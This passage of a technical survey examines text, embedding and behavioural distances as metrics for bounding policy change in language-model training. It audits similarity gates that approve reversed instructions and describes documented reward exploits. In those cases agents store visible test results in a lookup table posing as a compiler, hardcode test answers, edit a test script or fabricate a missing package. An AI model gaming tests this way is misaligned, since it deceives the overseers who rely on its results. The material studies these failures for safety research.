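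Keeping the stop words helps only a little. The original has seven words, each with weight 1/7, and the negation has eight, each with weight 1/8, so 1/8 of the weight has to move, all of it to "not". The paraphrase contains three new words, so 3/8 of the weight has to move. The negation would be further from the original than the paraphrase only if the weight moving to "not" travelled, on average, more than three times as far as the weight moving in the paraphrase.

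Swapping a word for its opposite often produces only a small distance too, because word vectors reflect context and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts. According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), opposites can therefore look as similar as synonyms.

Word Mover's Distance ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are at distance zero. It is therefore only a pseudometric between texts. Kusner and colleagues call it a metric, which is correct for word distributions, provided that the distance between words is a metric.

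The geometry of the word vectors also contributes less than the original results suggested. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2021) repeated the original document-classification tests in *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance* and found that most of the advantage over simple word counts came from normalizing for document length. With the same normalization, word counts were competitive. They also prove that comparing normalized word counts is a special case of word mover's distance in which all different words are equally far apart. With the commonly used 300-dimensional vectors, the two distances gave similar values, so in practice word mover's distance can behave much like the 0–1 distance applied word by word.

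### Distance between sentence embeddings

An encoder is a neural network that maps a whole text to one vector, its embedding. Encoders learn from many pairs of related texts, and search engines use them to find passages on the same topic as a query. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

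Of the three common ways to turn a cosine into a distance, one minus the cosine is the most popular, but it fails the triangle inequality. For three vectors in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the distance from the first to the last is 1 − cos 60° = 0.5, while the two 30-degree steps are 0.134 each, or 0.27 together. Six steps of 10 degrees would add up to only 0.09.

This also affects β. Suppose the loss gradient changes in proportion to the angle. A 1-degree step then changes the gradient by a sixtieth as much as a 60-degree step, but the distance is over 3,000 times smaller, so the change per unit of distance is more than 50 times larger. This ratio keeps growing as texts get closer together, and β depends on the pair with the largest ratio.

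The other two options are the angle between the vectors and the straight-line distance between them after scaling both to length 1, which equals √(2(1 − cos)). Both obey the triangle inequality. With the angle in radians, the two differ by at most a factor of π/2, so choosing one over the other changes ρ by at most that factor, about 1.6.

Both are pseudometrics on texts, because an encoder can map two texts to the same vector. This can easily happen with long texts. Most encoders cut off input at a maximum length, so two answers that differ only in the final paragraph may be at distance zero. If judges label them differently, the loss gradient changes even though the distance is zero, so no finite β exists.

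Cao computed cosines for the polar bear headlines with nine encoders. In eight of them, the negation was closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and in the ninth the two tied. The table uses the cosines from gte-base-en-v1.5, which were 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase.

| Distance | To the negation | To the paraphrase | Ratio | Status on texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Metric |
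| Edit, in words | 1 | 3 | 3 | Metric |
| Edit, divided by the longer length | 0.125 | 0.375 | 3 | Fails the triangle inequality |
| Word mover's, without stop words | 0 | Above 0 | Infinite | Pseudometric |
| One minus cosine | 0.06 | 0.18 | 3 | Fails the triangle inequality |
| Straight line | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.7 | Pseudometric |
| Angle | 20° | 35° | 1.8 | Pseudometric |

The straight-line ratio ranges from 1.0 to 1.7 across the nine encoders. The bridge example used much more favourable illustrative embedding distances, 0.1 for the paraphrase and 0.3 for the exploit. With the measured ratios, no encoder would have brought ρ below 1.

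This headline is only one example, and it is worse than average. Cao also ran the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Where people rated two sentences as nearly equivalent (0.8 to 1), the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77 per cent of cases. Where they rated them 0.6 to 0.8, each was closer about half the time, and where they saw almost no similarity, the negation was closer 99 per cent of the time. A negated sentence is therefore about as far from the original as a sentence that says roughly the same thing with some details changed.

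*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) made the test more precise. Its software parses a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, makes one change to the graph and generates a new sentence from it. Two people checked 200 of the new sentences and confirmed that the meaning had changed in nearly all of them. Across 29 encoders, the altered sentence was at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase was in 31 per cent of cases when the change was an antonym, 29 per cent when it was a negation and 21 per cent when two participants swapped roles.

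Scores varied widely between encoders and between the two sources of paraphrases. Most encoders scored above 0.9 on a combined measure of accuracy when the paraphrases reused most of the original wording. Only one scored above 0.8 on the other source, where paraphrases shared far fewer words with the original. Both sources were tested with the same encoders, so much of the difficulty comes from how the paraphrase is worded.

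A single word also has less influence on the embedding of a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about grant funding that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98.

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" into texts and measured how much the two distributions of cosines overlapped. One Dutch encoder separated the two insertions almost perfectly on short Dutch descriptions of job skills, with an overlap of 0.02. On English web text its overlap was 0.94, and two other encoders were above 0.94 on every dataset. The words were inserted at random positions, so many of the sentences were ungrammatical,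 which may explain some of these results. Still, an encoder that works on one kind of text may not work on another.

Replacing the encoder with a larger model's internal activations may not produce a distance that treats texts with the same meaning as close. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word form made activations more similar than sharing a meaning did.

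### The audit of similarity gates

Developers already use embedding distance to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. A similarity gate computes the cosine between two texts' embeddings and compares it with a fixed threshold. Software uses these gates to remove duplicate documents, grade answers, reuse stored replies and check that a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, August 2026) audits them.

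The audit's main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of texts with the same meaning gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if every same-meaning pair scores higher than every different-meaning pair, 0.5 on average for random scores, and 0 if the order is always reversed. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for one minus cosine, the angle and the straight-line distance.

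A natural test set is misleading because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by writing a new sentence. In Frias's material, a typical reversal and its original shared 72 per cent of the distinct words found in either text, while a full restatement and its original shared 6 per cent. On pairs like these, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task and at most 0.04 in the rest, meaning that nearly every reversal scored as more similar to the original than nearly every restatement did.

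This result alone can't show whether embeddings miss the meaning or capture it but respond more strongly to the wording. Frias therefore used a 2×2 design that varies decision and wording separately. Each original instruction or hypothesis had four variants, one for each combination of same or opposite decision and similar or different words. Ten originals for each of two tasks gave 80 pairs of an original and a variant. Frias scored every pair with nine encoder configurations, built from seven underlying models.

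All nine detected differences in wording almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.975 and 1.000. They were worse at distinguishing same from opposite decisions when word overlap was held equal, with AUROCs between 0.440 and 0.815. The configuration used in the deployed system that Frias audited performed at chance on this comparison, scoring 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other.

The better encoders clearly do register reversals. When paraphrases and complete reversals both shared about 72 per cent of their words with the original, the two strongest encoders separated them with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90 across the two tasks. With overlap held equal, reversing the decision moved the embedding further than restating it in 29 of 36 comparisons. The popular idea that embeddings cannot represent negation at all is probably partly a result of unbalanced test sets.

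For a ground metric, however, the relevant comparison is the one that doesn't match restatements and reversals for overlap. A policy that changes during training can reverse a conclusion with one word and rephrase everything else, and the metric has to measure both changes on the same scale. Without that matching, a restatement moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as a reversal in all 180 comparisons.

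The deployed system's guard was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction had drifted from the original, which it defined as a cosine below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 edits that broke the meaning, and it caught none of them because all had cosines of at least 0.832. One edit changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, with a cosine of 0.9608. The guard also approved the 15 faithful rewrites.

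A stricter threshold would not have made it accurate. Even with the threshold tuned on the test data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful rewrites) was at most 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The closest of the 56 edits had a cosine of 0.9997, a straight-line distance of about 0.02, while the farthest faithful rewrite had a cosine of 0.869, a distance of 0.51. Since ε and β can come from different pairs of outputs, the relevant ratio is the second distance divided by the first, about 20. If a policy moved probability between such rewrites as quickly as in the bridge example, and the closest edit changed the judges' label from 1 to 0, ρ would be about 20 even if the rewrites were harmless.

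The guard did worse on two other kinds of edit than on negation, where its AUROC was roughly 0.44 in both sets of texts. On edits that changed "must" to "should", its AUROC was 0 in one set and 0.125 in the other. For changed quantities or units, it was 0.160 and 0.067. A metric that handles "not" correctly could still treat a tenfold overdose as very close to the correct dose.

The numbers come from a small study with only ten pairs in each cell of the design, so most results for a single encoder and overlap level could be due to chance. One annotator assigned the labels, and one language model generated the texts, all short instructions or hypotheses in a software or clinical style. Frias examined only one deployed system end to end. The range from 0.440 to 0.815 is therefore a rough guide, though the basic pattern agrees with the larger tests by Cao and Li and colleagues.

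Word overlap does not fully explain why cosine similarity can place opposites close together. *semanticfa* (2026), a paper on software for analysing questionnaires, compares "I am the life of the party" with its opposite, "I keep in the background", and with a compatible statement, "I make friends easily". The cosine was 0.35 for the opposite and 0.32 for the compatible statement, although the opposite shares almost no words with the original. The original and its opposite are both about sociability, and this shared topic evidently also brings them together.

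### Whether encoders can learn negation

Training an encoder can increase the distance between a sentence and its negation. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences, then trained an encoder to keep each sentence close to its hedged versions ("will probably go") and far from its negated ones ("will not go").

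Their example compares "Global warming is real" with a reversal, "Global warming is a hoax", and a paraphrase, "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Before training, the cosine was 0.81 with the reversal and 0.78 with the paraphrase. After training, the cosines were 0.39 and 0.85, respectively. In straight-line distance, the paraphrase went from 1.08 times as far away as the reversal to 0.50 times as far. A ground metric needs this ordering, with the paraphrase closer than the reversal.

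Results on test sets were more modest. On a search benchmark where the encoder must rank two contrasting documents correctly for each of two queries, the score rose from 8 to 41 per cent, where guessing gives 25. The average over four negation benchmarks rose from 32 to 54. General performance fell slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1. Retrieval fell more, from 43 to 36, though that would matter little to someone who only wants a ground metric.

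The treatment of hedges is more worrying, because an encoder that learns to keep "will" close to "will probably" might also keep "must" close to "should", the change that the guard in Frias's audit handled worst. How far a hedged answer should be from a confident one depends on the judges. If they reward admitting doubt, the two can have very different labels.

Cao keeps the encoder fixed and reweights the coordinates of its vectors, giving more weight to those that separate paraphrases from negations in a set of training examples. On the headline-style test, this raised average accuracy from 77 to 82 per cent, while agreement with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. On a harder test that mixes negations with antonyms, where guessing gives 33 per cent, 200 examples were enough to raise the average from 59 to 74. The best encoder, built on a 7-billion-parameter language model,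 went from 82 to 87. Before reweighting, a smaller model of the same family scored 55 and another 7-billion-parameter model scored 59, so size alone doesn't determine accuracy.

The success of such a light adjustment suggests that the embeddings contain negation but that other features outweigh it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), a study of encoders that match text to images, supports this. It reports that adding "not" shifted a concept's embedding by 31 per cent of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts, and that this shift ranked images with an AUROC of 0.70.

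*Know-Thy-Not* (2026), also about matching text to images, argues that a single vector is the wrong format because it can dilute a negated concept but never reject it. This matters less for a ground metric, which only needs "dog" and "no dog" to be far apart and doesn't need "no dog" to be far from pictures of dogs.

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* that an encoder which groups texts by topic must leave some reversals and role swaps closer to the original text than some paraphrases, a difficulty that applies here. In their experiments, training on altered sentences moved negations further from the originals but separated role swaps much less clearly. It also reduced retrieval performance by 8 to 9 per cent in three encoders and by 40 per cent in a fourth.

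Their alternative is a separate verifier, a small network that takes the similarities between all pairs of words in two texts and predicts whether the meaning is the same. It rejected altered sentences much more reliably than the cosine did. *semanticfa* describes a score computed with a language model, equal to the estimated probability that one text implies the other minus the probability that it contradicts it. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative for opposites. Frias tried a classifier of this kind in place of the guard's cosine. Its AUROC was 0.83 on the first set of texts but 0.53 on a second set from a separate writing session, so good results on familiar texts may not carry over to new ones.

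Scores like these are also not distances. Implication is not symmetric, since "the bridge is closed to all traffic" implies "the bridge is closed to lorries" but not the reverse. Averaging the two directions makes the score symmetric. To enforce the triangle inequality as well, one can convert the score to a non-negative dissimilarity and define the distance as the smallest total over all chains of intermediate texts. But if the verifier then wrongly judges one "safe" answer equivalent to one "unsafe" answer, every paraphrase of the first is linked by a short chain to every paraphrase of the second.

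## How can outputs be compared by what they do?

A behavioural distance compares two outputs by their consequences. Two programs that always give the same results can be at distance zero even if they share no line of code, and two commands that differ by one character can be far apart. One can build such a distance by running both outputs on the same inputs, comparing the rewards that follow them, or reducing each agent run to a few numbers. All of these methods capture only the consequences that someone chose to measure, so outputs that differ only in other ways are at distance zero.

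### Running two programs on the same inputs

Suppose two programs decide whether a year is a leap year. The short one returns "yes" for every year divisible by 4. The full one also applies the Gregorian rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The programs disagree about 1700, 1800 and 1900 but agree about 2000, so they disagree three times in every 400 years.

An execution-based distance is the share of test inputs on which two programs give different results. For the calendar programs, it depends heavily on the tests.

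| Test years | Distance |
|---|---|
| Every year from 1601 to 2000 | 0.0075 |
| Every year from 1901 to 2099 | 0 |
| 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2000 | 0.75 |

The middle row has 199 tests and still misses the difference, because the programs really do agree throughout that period.

If the tests are a random sample of the inputs that matter, the probability that they all miss a difference between two programs is (1 − p)^m, where m is the number of tests and p is the fraction of inputs on which the programs differ (*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, 2025). For the calendar programs, ten tests miss the difference 93 per cent of the time, and 1,000 tests miss it about once in 1,900 attempts. The paper argues that most real defects affect a sizeable share of inputs, so a few hundred tests are enough. But the formula requires the tests to be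 independent of the programs, and a policy trained against a fixed set of tests can learn to write programs that pass them and fail elsewhere. If programs may run forever, no procedure can decide for every pair whether the two always agree.

He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, sample ten programs for the same task and measure the distance between the programs using only ten inputs. Their theory is that a language model whose programs disagree has probably got the task wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, their better measure distinguished correct from incorrect programs with an AUROC above 0.8 for each of four models.

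He and colleagues also had to decide how far apart two crashes are. On a given input, the distance is 1 if only one program crashes, 0.8 if both crash with different errors and 0.6 if both crash with the same error. Suppose two programs crash with the same error on nine of ten inputs. If they also agree on the tenth, they are grouped together at distance 0. If they return different values on the tenth, the distance is (9 × 0.6 + 1)/10 = 0.64. *DIFUZZI* (2026), a tool that compares programs on up to 1,000 generated inputs, counts any two failures as the same outcome, so the same pair would be at distance 0.1. The choice of crash distances barely affected the predictions of correctness, but a sensitivity bound uses the distances themselves.

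Comparing exact outputs also fails when a task has many right answers. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks include random operations and side effects, valid programs often produce different outputs. Comparing programs by which conditions in the task's specification they satisfy addresses this problem, and gave an AUROC of 0.67 on that benchmark. Two programs that satisfy the same conditions are then at distance zero, even if they behave differently in other ways.

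The source of the test inputs also matters. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiffCodeGen, a system for picking the best of several programs. It searches for inputs that reach new parts of one candidate's code, so a branch that exists only in another candidate may never run. The system then compares two programs only on inputs that both can process, which can break the triangle inequality. Suppose programs A and C return 1 and 2 on one input, B crashes on it, and all three return 5 on another. Then A and B are at distance 0, and so are B and C, but A and C are at distance 0.5.

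Even a perfect test of equivalence can cause trouble for the convergence theorem. A reward model usually reads the text of a program, so two programs that behave identically but look different will often have different loss gradients. If their distance is zero, no finite β exists. The bridge example avoided this because the paraphrase had the same tone and label as the original, and nothing else entered the loss. A developer could show the reward model only the test results, or add a small multiple of a text distance to the behavioural one. The second option can make β finite, but possibly very large. (The loss-induced distance avoids the problem because it is built from the gradients.)

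### Following the consequences of an action

A tool call can be harder to judge than a program because its effects may appear much later. Bisimulation metrics account for these delayed effects. Bisimulation dates from the 1980s and defines when two processes are interchangeable. In a decision problem, two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar.

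Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that a tiny change in one probability can destroy this equivalence, and proposed a distance in its place. If there is only one possible action in each state, their distance satisfies

d(s, s′) = (1 − c)·|r(s) − r(s′)| + c·W1(P(s), P(s′)).

Here r(s) is the immediate reward in state s, P(s) is the distribution of the next state, and c is a discount factor between 0 and 1 (usually written γ) that sets the weight of the future. The ground metric inside W1 is d itself, so d appears on both sides of the equation. If several actions are possible, d is the largest value over all of them. The distance between two outputs is then the distance between the states they lead to.

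Suppose a company asks an agent to set up a backup of its data, and the agent can run either of two similar commands. One leads to state A, where the backup works, and the other leads to state B, where the backup is corrupt and nobody knows. The main disk has a 10 per cent chance of failing each month. If it fails in state A, the company restores its data and stays in A. If it fails in state B, the company moves to state C, where the data are permanently lost. The reward is 1 for each month in which the company has its data and 0 otherwise. With c = 0.9, the three distances are as follows.

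1. A and C differ in reward by 1, and both states are permanent. So d(A, C) = 0.1 + 0.9·d(A, C), which gives d(A, C) = 1.
2. B and C also differ in reward by 1, but B turns into C with probability 0.1. So d(B, C) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9·d(B, C), which gives d(B, C) = 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.53.
3. A and B have the same reward, so only the future separates them. Next month A is still A, while B is still B with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1. So d(A, B) = 0.9 × (0.9·d(A, B) + 0.1 × 1), which gives d(A, B) = 0.09/0.19 ≈ 0.47.

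For larger problems, we can set all distances to zero and apply the formula repeatedly. In the backup example, the distance between A and B is still 0 after the first pass and 0.009 after the second. The error after n passes is at most cⁿ, so 44 passes are enough to bring it within 0.01.

Ferns and colleagues also prove that the distance limits how much two states can differ in value, the total discounted reward an agent can expect from each. When values are scaled by 1 − c, they differ by at most d. In the example, the scaled values of A and B are 1 and 0.53, and their difference equals d. Scaled value is therefore 1-Lipschitz under this metric, whereas under edit distance, changing one character in a command could change the value enormously.

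The guarantee applies only to the chosen reward and discount. Suppose the company instead rewards the agent for each month in which the backup log records success, as it does in all three states. The table shows the distance between the working and the corrupt backup under both rewards.

| Discount c | Reward for having the data | Reward for a successful log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
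| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0 |

A low discount factor makes the corrupt backup look almost harmless, because the loss usually comes later. With the proxy reward, the distance between the two backups is zero at every discount factor. The formula counts a difference in where two states lead only through the difference in reward it eventually causes. A bisimulation metric built on a reward model that can't distinguish an exploit from an honest output therefore can't distinguish them either.

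Building the metric on the reward model also makes the definition circular. Each refit changes r, and with it every distance between outputs, but the convergence theorem requires one fixed metric for all models. A developer would have to freeze one reward to measure distance, and any errors in that reward would remain in the metric.

A later version of the metric assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy and compares the average rewards in the two states. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-state example in which this misses a difference in behaviour. In two of the states, the policy chooses at random between an action with reward 0 and an action with reward 1, but which action has reward 1 differs between the states. The average rewards are equal, so the distance is zero. The paper proposes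 averaging the differences between individual actions instead. But two independent draws from a random policy often differ, so a state with random behaviour is at a positive distance from itself, and the result is no longer a metric.

Computing bisimulation metrics exactly takes a lot of work. In the original algorithm, the work grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so ten times as many states require over 10,000 times as much work. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a process without choices, the metric is the smallest total discounted difference in reward over all ways of matching two states' possible futures. The paper uses this result to compute the metric much faster, but its method still works through every pair of states. The state of a language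 agent is its entire history, and with just ten possible replies in each of 20 turns there are 10²⁰ histories.

Most current work therefore trains a neural network to learn the distances. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual approach of training an encoder so that the distance between two states' vectors matches their bisimulation distance. The learned distances include the encoder's errors.

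### Replacing the reward with a judgement of meaning

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, adapted the recursion to language agents that use tools. They replaced the difference in reward with a language model's judgement of two actions. The distance is 0 for actions that imply each other, 1 for contradictory actions, and 0.5 for all other pairs. Calls to the same tool with equivalent arguments count as equivalent, while calls whose arguments lead to different outcomes count as contradictory. The distance between two runs is the discounted sum of these judgements over all turns.

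They wanted an agent to behave the same way each time it attempts a task. They trained a network on pairs of runs to predict the expected disagreement from any point in a conversation, then rewarded agents for keeping it low. With a 7-billion-parameter model on ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, the measured disagreement fell from 0.67 to 0.32. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, it stayed at about 0.87. Each result comes from a handful of tasks, with eight runs per task.

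This distance doesn't depend on a proxy reward, so it would separate the two backup commands if the judge recognized that one of them produces a corrupt copy. It also doesn't measure success. In one task, training made the runs more alike because the agent failed more consistently, and average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125.

The expected disagreement can't replace W1, because it is positive even between two sets of runs from the same unpredictable agent. The distance between two individual runs could still serve as a ground metric. Its main weakness is that it compares actions turn by turn. If two runs are identical except that one begins with an extra look-up, every later action in that run comes one turn late, and the two runs may appear to disagree almost throughout.

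### Summarising whole runs

Reducing each run to a short description avoids the need to match turns. Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, do this with a function they call a behavioural embedding map, which might record the final state, the list of actions or the total reward. To compare two policies, they run each one many times, apply the map to every run, and compute a smoothed Wasserstein distance between the two sets of descriptions. They use this distance to steer the training of simple reinforcement-learning agents towards some behaviours and away from others.

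Suppose an agent looks up customers' orders and sometimes reads their private messages to find the order number. After a refit of the reward model, it does this in 60 per cent of runs, up from 10 per cent. The agent always finds the order, so if the map records only whether it did, W1 is 0. If the map also records whether the agent opened the messages, as 0 or 1, W1 is 0.5. A map that records the total reward gives 0 again unless the reward penalises reading the messages.

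Pacchiano and colleagues acknowledge that different policies can have identical descriptions, and they call their own maps simple heuristics. They also offer a version that compares what the policies do in a set of situations chosen in advance. If the distance between actions is suitable, a result of zero means that the policies act alike in the situations the user cares about. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar distance and proves that it is only a pseudometric, because it ignores differences in situations that have probability zero. The chosen situations have the same role as the test years for the calendar programs.

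Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, apply W1 to the runs of language agents. They describe each run by 12 to 16 numbers, such as how deeply the agent nests its subtasks and how many steps of each type it takes. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model attempted 300 software repairs in each of two harnesses (the programs that write an agent's prompts and run its commands). W1 between the harnesses was 3.81. In one harness, the agent read code 50 times per run and had a success rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 17 times and 6.4 per cent in the other.

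The figure of 3.81 should be compared with the distance between runs of the same harness. Splitting each harness's runs into two random halves gave a W1 between the halves of 1.48 for one harness and 1.74 for the other. Small samples in many dimensions look far apart even when they come from the same distribution.

The coordinates deliberately omit content such as object names, so a run that deletes the right file and one that deletes the wrong file can have exactly the same description. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared 52 pairs of groups of runs and found a clear separation in 33. The least distinct pair was heating and cooling an object in a simulated household, two tasks that have the same sequence of steps but opposite results. W1 for that pair was only 1.48 times the baseline.

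Adding coordinates doesn't necessarily help. On an arithmetic puzzle, going from 12 to 34 coordinates raised W1 between two search strategies from 2.97 to 5.65 but didn't improve predictions of whether a model would succeed. An extra coordinate can never reduce W1, so it can raise ε but not lower it. It lowers β only if it increases the distance between the outputs whose gradients differ most relative to their distance. The comparisons of agent runs rescale each coordinate by its spread in the data being compared, so the units can change from one comparison to the next. A sensitivity bound would need a single scale for all pairs of models.

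Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, use an encoder to embed each step of an agent's run together with its context. They then compute W1 between the agent's current steps and those from successful runs, and use the result to decide which steps deserve credit. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on seven question-answering tests from 39.5 to about 44 per cent. However, the embeddings represent what the agent wrote, not what happened as a result, so reversals and changed quantities may again produce only small distances. The reward also determines which runs count as successful, so a run that exploits the reward is included among them.

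### The cost of long runs

Computing W1 usually takes far less compute than producing the runs. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the whole comparison added about two seconds, or 0.8 per cent, to each training step. The comparison of two harnesses needed 600 runs with up to 100 model calls each, or as many as 60,000 calls for a single distance. An agent that sends emails or deletes files also needs a simulated environment, where it may behave differently than it would in the real one.

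The computing time needed to compare programs depends on whether all comparisons use the same inputs. Comparing two samples of 1,000 programs on 1,000 shared inputs takes two million short executions, because each program runs once on each input. If a tool instead spends a minute generating new inputs for each of the million pairs of programs, the comparison takes almost two years of computing time.

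In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compare agents without new runs, by calculating the probability each agent assigns to the actions in a fixed set of recorded runs. Agents with similar patterns of probabilities should behave similarly. To test this, they ran eight models in a simulated household and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their runs, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The estimate from recorded runs ranked the 28 pairs of models in almost the same order as the measured divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

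However, the estimates were too high by a median factor of 7.5. This matters little for finding similar agents, but an equal error in ε would turn a contraction factor of 0.2 into 1.5. KL divergence also has no ground metric. It depends only on how probable each exact run is under the two agents, so replacing a command with an equivalent one can count as much as replacing it with a destructive one.

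## How can a reward exploit be close to ordinary outputs under one distance and far under another?

An exploit is far from ordinary outputs under a distance that measures something it changes, and close under other distances. Documented exploits change such different things that edit, embedding and behavioural distance each fail to separate some of them from honest work. A small Wasserstein shift is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a policy can become much worse while its outputs barely move under the chosen distance.

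### Exploits in code

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests. Hidden tests then combined the same features in more realistic ways. On one task, writing a C compiler, an agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looks up these results, and it passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

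Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Suppose the distance between two programs is the share of tests that one passes and the other fails. The benchmark includes a reference compiler that passes every test, so a program's distance from it is the share of tests the program fails.

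| Program | Distance to the reference, visible tests | Distance to the reference, hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Genuine attempt | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The exploit is much closer to a correct compiler than the honest attempt is when distance is measured on the visible tests, but much further away when it is measured on the hidden tests. Under edit distance, the exploit and the honest attempt are at least 5,000 lines apart, because their lengths differ by that much.

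If the tests that define the distance also determine the reward, any program with full marks is at distance zero from a correct one. This can happen without deliberate cheating. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query, and that code failed on queries that combined types. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, so its distance to the reference was 0 on the visible tests and 0.65 on the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues found that failures of this kind were much more common than deliberate exploits.

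Visible and hidden test pass rates could differ more on larger programs. They differed by at most 21 percentage points where the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, but by as much as 100 points where it had more than 25,000. Adding harder tests to the visible set narrowed the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 points but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task. A developer who wants a behavioural metric should probably keep the tests that define it out of the reward.

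Other exploits need only a few lines. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents hard programming problems in a folder that also held the tests and the script that runs them. Some agents wrote the expected answers to particular tests into their programs. One agent changed the test script, although its program was correct. A distance that compares only submitted programs would be zero between that run and an honest run with the same program, so the metric would have to compare the whole folder to detect the tampering.

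Hidden tests also miss some exploits. In three cases, an agent passed all the visible and hidden tests with a shortcut that doesn't solve the general problem, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Gabor and colleagues found that language models reading the code were better at detecting such solutions.

A program's behavior can depend as much on the machine it runs on as on its inputs. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes tests that passed only because the agent had written its own replacement for a missing software package. The result is indistinguishable from a working installation on the agent's machine, but it may fail on a machine without the replacement. Telling agents not to do this made the problem smaller but did not eliminate it.

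Exploits remain common when they are easy to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classed the agent's final solution as reward hacking in 57 per cent of their verdicts. Prompts that stressed valid methods did not reliably lower the rate.

### Exploits in chat answers

The opposite problem occurs when two answers mean the same thing but earn different rewards. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested how often ten leading reward models still preferred the better of two responses after changes that should not affect which is better. It applied 28 kinds of change, including paraphrases, typos, extra spaces and renamed variables in code, to response pairs from a standard test of reward models.

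Accuracy fell for every kind of reward model tested. Swapping the formats of the right and wrong answers to mathematics problems reduced one model's accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. Some changes hardly affected the rankings but moved the scores a lot. A policy trained on those scores can gain reward by rewording its answers without improving them.

For three of the alterations, Wu and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the embeddings of the original and altered text. This limit is loose. All 56 meaning-breaking edits in Frias's audit would have met it, though the two studies used different encoders.

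A faithful rewording is at behavioural distance zero from the original, so if their scores differ, the reward has no finite Lipschitz constant under that distance. To smooth reward models, Wu and colleagues added a training penalty of ten times the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat, the penalty reduced the average accuracy loss on altered pairs from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points, but accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 93.6 to 90.5 per cent. The penalty also helped with alterations that were not used in training. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same benchmark to compare other training methods.

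A toy experiment shows how little text an exploit may need. In *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a small GPT-2 model earned up to 0.5 for positive sentiment, but 1.0 for any text that contained a certain philosopher's name. After ordinary training, 85 per cent of its texts contained the name. A modified training method reduced this to 26 per cent, yet the two groups of models scored almost the same on sentiment alone. The exploit was one word away from ordinary text and had a large effect on reward, but it did little harm by that measure. (A human reader would probably have tired of the name.)

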